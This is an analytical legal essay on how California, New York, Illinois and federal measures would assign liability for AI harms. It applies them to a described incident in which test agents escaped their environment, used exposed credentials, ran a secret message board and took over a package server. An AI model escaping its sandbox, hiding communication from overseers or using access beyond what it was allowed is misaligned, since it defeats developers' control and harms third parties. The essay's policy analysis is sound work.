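California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's published risk framework to explain how it secures unreleased model weights and what it does about models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use.

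The public cannot read those summaries. The California Legislature removed assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. That exemption applies to requests to public bodies, so a victim who has already sued could still ask the court to order the developer to hand over its own copies.

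New York's RAISE Act requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, among other subjects, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *The Computer & Internet Lawyer* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

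Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to check each year whether the developer complies with its framework, including the parts on internal use. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, from which a future claimant could learn what the company knew about its weaknesses.

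None of the three laws lets an injured outsider sue for damages. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly bar private lawsuits under them, while California's SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek penalties but has no such express bar. That difference might help a group like LASST, which could argue that violating SB 53 is an unlawful business practice and seek an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law.

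California also lets employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An on-call engineer who mainly keeps the servers running might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 and SB 315 leave ordinary tort claims in place. Both provide that their duties are cumulative with other duties and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has a section on "duties and obligations" that probably does the same, since the act borrows so much from California's. A developer therefore cannot defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it filed every report.

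### Bills that would limit liability

The RISE Act, a federal bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes a mistake while using AI for a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about the model's design and limits. The bill would not apply to harm caused by a hacking test, because no professional is using the model for a client.

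Under Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. It must also involve either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

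Because of the threshold, a careless developer that met the conditions would have to pay for a $900 million loss but not for a $1 billion one, so it would have less reason to prevent the larger loss.

To meet the bill's main conditions, a developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model and published the transparency report "at the time of" the release. A developer could hardly meet the reporting condition for a model it never released. However, the bill waives both conditions if the developer foresees no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated. A developer with a suitable protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for advanced models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. Neither alternative requires a release, so the protection could extend to internal tests.

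OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it focused on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems, according to Quartz (2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, told WIRED that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, as quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). His group commissioned or ran the poll, and the question, as he describes it, didn't mention the conditions a developer would have to meet to be exempt. The bill missed several committee deadlines, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

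California's SB 813 originally included a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Under an early draft, the Attorney General would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models (BillTrack50, *CA SB813*, 2025), and certification could have protected the developer in a civil action (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2025). By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission instead (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026).

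Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, with no safe harbour and no commission. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, called it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI risk. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to be audited. If a model's development, modification or use harms someone, an auditor's use of a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". (GovBuddy's summary still describes the abandoned commission.) The state has until 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors, so the rule will probably have little effect before then.

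### Immunity in return for audits

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers a reason to let outsiders see their internal tests. With immunity, developers would be less afraid that an auditor's findings will become evidence in a lawsuit, and they would know in advance what they had to do. Specialist auditors may also be better than jurors at judging whether a sandbox is secure, and they can revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

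Policy writer Dean Ball has proposed protecting developers certified by private bodies from claims over their customers' misuse of a model. A victim of such misuse could still sue the customer. When an agent escapes from a developer's own test, there is no customer, so immunity for the developer would leave the victim with nobody to sue except, perhaps, a supplier of faulty software.

An audit also covers a company's precautions only at a particular time. OpenAI changed its test environment between 4 and 7 July, and the agents found a new way out within a day. An auditor who approved the environment in June could not have assessed the changed version, yet a safe harbour based on that approval might have protected OpenAI.

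SB 813 bars approved auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that fails too many clients may still lose business. If a favourable report brought immunity from billion-dollar claims, developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

When Congress restricted claims against vaccine makers in 1986, it also created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, to compensate people injured by vaccines. SB 3444 would take away claims without creating a fund to replace them.

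For unreleased models, California's rule is fairer than immunity. A developer can use a good audit as evidence that it took care, and a victim can answer that the developer ignored the auditor's warnings or changed the test afterwards. However, developers have less reason to pay for an audit when they are unsure how much it will help them in court. Illinois avoids that problem by making audits compulsory.

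### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace state law expressly. This is called preemption, and it can end tort claims even if the federal statute does not mention them. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery. A federal statute barred states from adding their own safety "requirements" for medical devices. The US Supreme Court held that the statute ruled out the patient's negligence and strict liability claims because federal regulators had approved the catheter.

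Whether a federal law blocks a state tort claim depends heavily on the law's wording and purpose. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the US Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law for a worker's contamination with plutonium, even though only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it rejected a claim over a car without an airbag, even though the federal statute had a clause preserving tort claims, because the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers choose between safety devices.

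A federal ban on state regulation of AI development could end negligence claims over internal tests unless Congress clearly preserved them. Hugging Face could still sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law, but would have to prove intentional access. The AI LEAD Act would be much less disruptive because it would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give stronger protection.

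In July 2025, Congress removed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from the budget bill. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes two later attempts. Congress left a proposed clause out of the annual defence bill, and the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into whether state AI laws obstruct telephone services. Bonta, California's attorney general, and 23 other attorneys general replied that the commission has no authority over AI.

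In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a law that would preempt them. The order alone cannot abolish a state's tort law. In July 2026, Crowell described the three state laws as essentially a national framework "even without federal action". As of mid-November, Congress does not appear to have passed a statute displacing tort claims against AI developers.

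State legislators have provided for changes in federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. SB 3444's protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, so a federal safety law could restore claims that Illinois had removed.

### Three measures applied to the July intrusion

The AI LEAD Act, if passed as drafted, would apply to lawsuits filed afterwards, even if the harm had already occurred. The date of the July intrusion would therefore not prevent the Act from applying, and OpenAI would count as a developer because it built the models for its own commercial use. The bill also treats financial injury as harm, which would avoid the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

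Hugging Face probably could not sue, because the bill gives that right to the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A heading refers to "harm to business or consumer", but the drafters used "person", not "individual", when they meant to include companies. An individual whose exposed credentials the agents had used could sue if they lost money as a result. OpenAI would reply that it had never sold or distributed the research prototype, and this defense would have a good chance of success because of the bill's wording on defective design.

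SB 53 was in force in July, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the attack. No one is known to have been hurt, and the losses were far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The state would have to rely on the category of reportable incident in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' secret message board and takeover of the package server might qualify, although evading a control is not always deceptive. OpenAI could cite an exception for evaluations designed to produce such behaviour. The state would answer that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking of practice targets, not of its own network.

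The reporting deadline matters as much as the definition. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers an incident. If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that rule had been in force and the alert had been enough to support that belief, the report would have been due on 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted the tests.

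OpenAI could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 if it failed to report or did not follow its own framework. California's complaint contains no separate claim under that law, and Hugging Face would receive none of the penalty.

SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI from liability to Hugging Face even if Illinois law had applied, because the losses were too small. The bill could have applied if the agents had instead shut down hospitals in Illinois and seriously injured 100 patients. OpenAI might have met the bill's conditions without releasing the prototype, because it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. If so, the patients would have had to prove that OpenAI was reckless when it let the June run continue or restarted the tests in July. They would recover nothing if they could prove only negligence, though they could have sued in negligence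 if just 99 of them had been injured.
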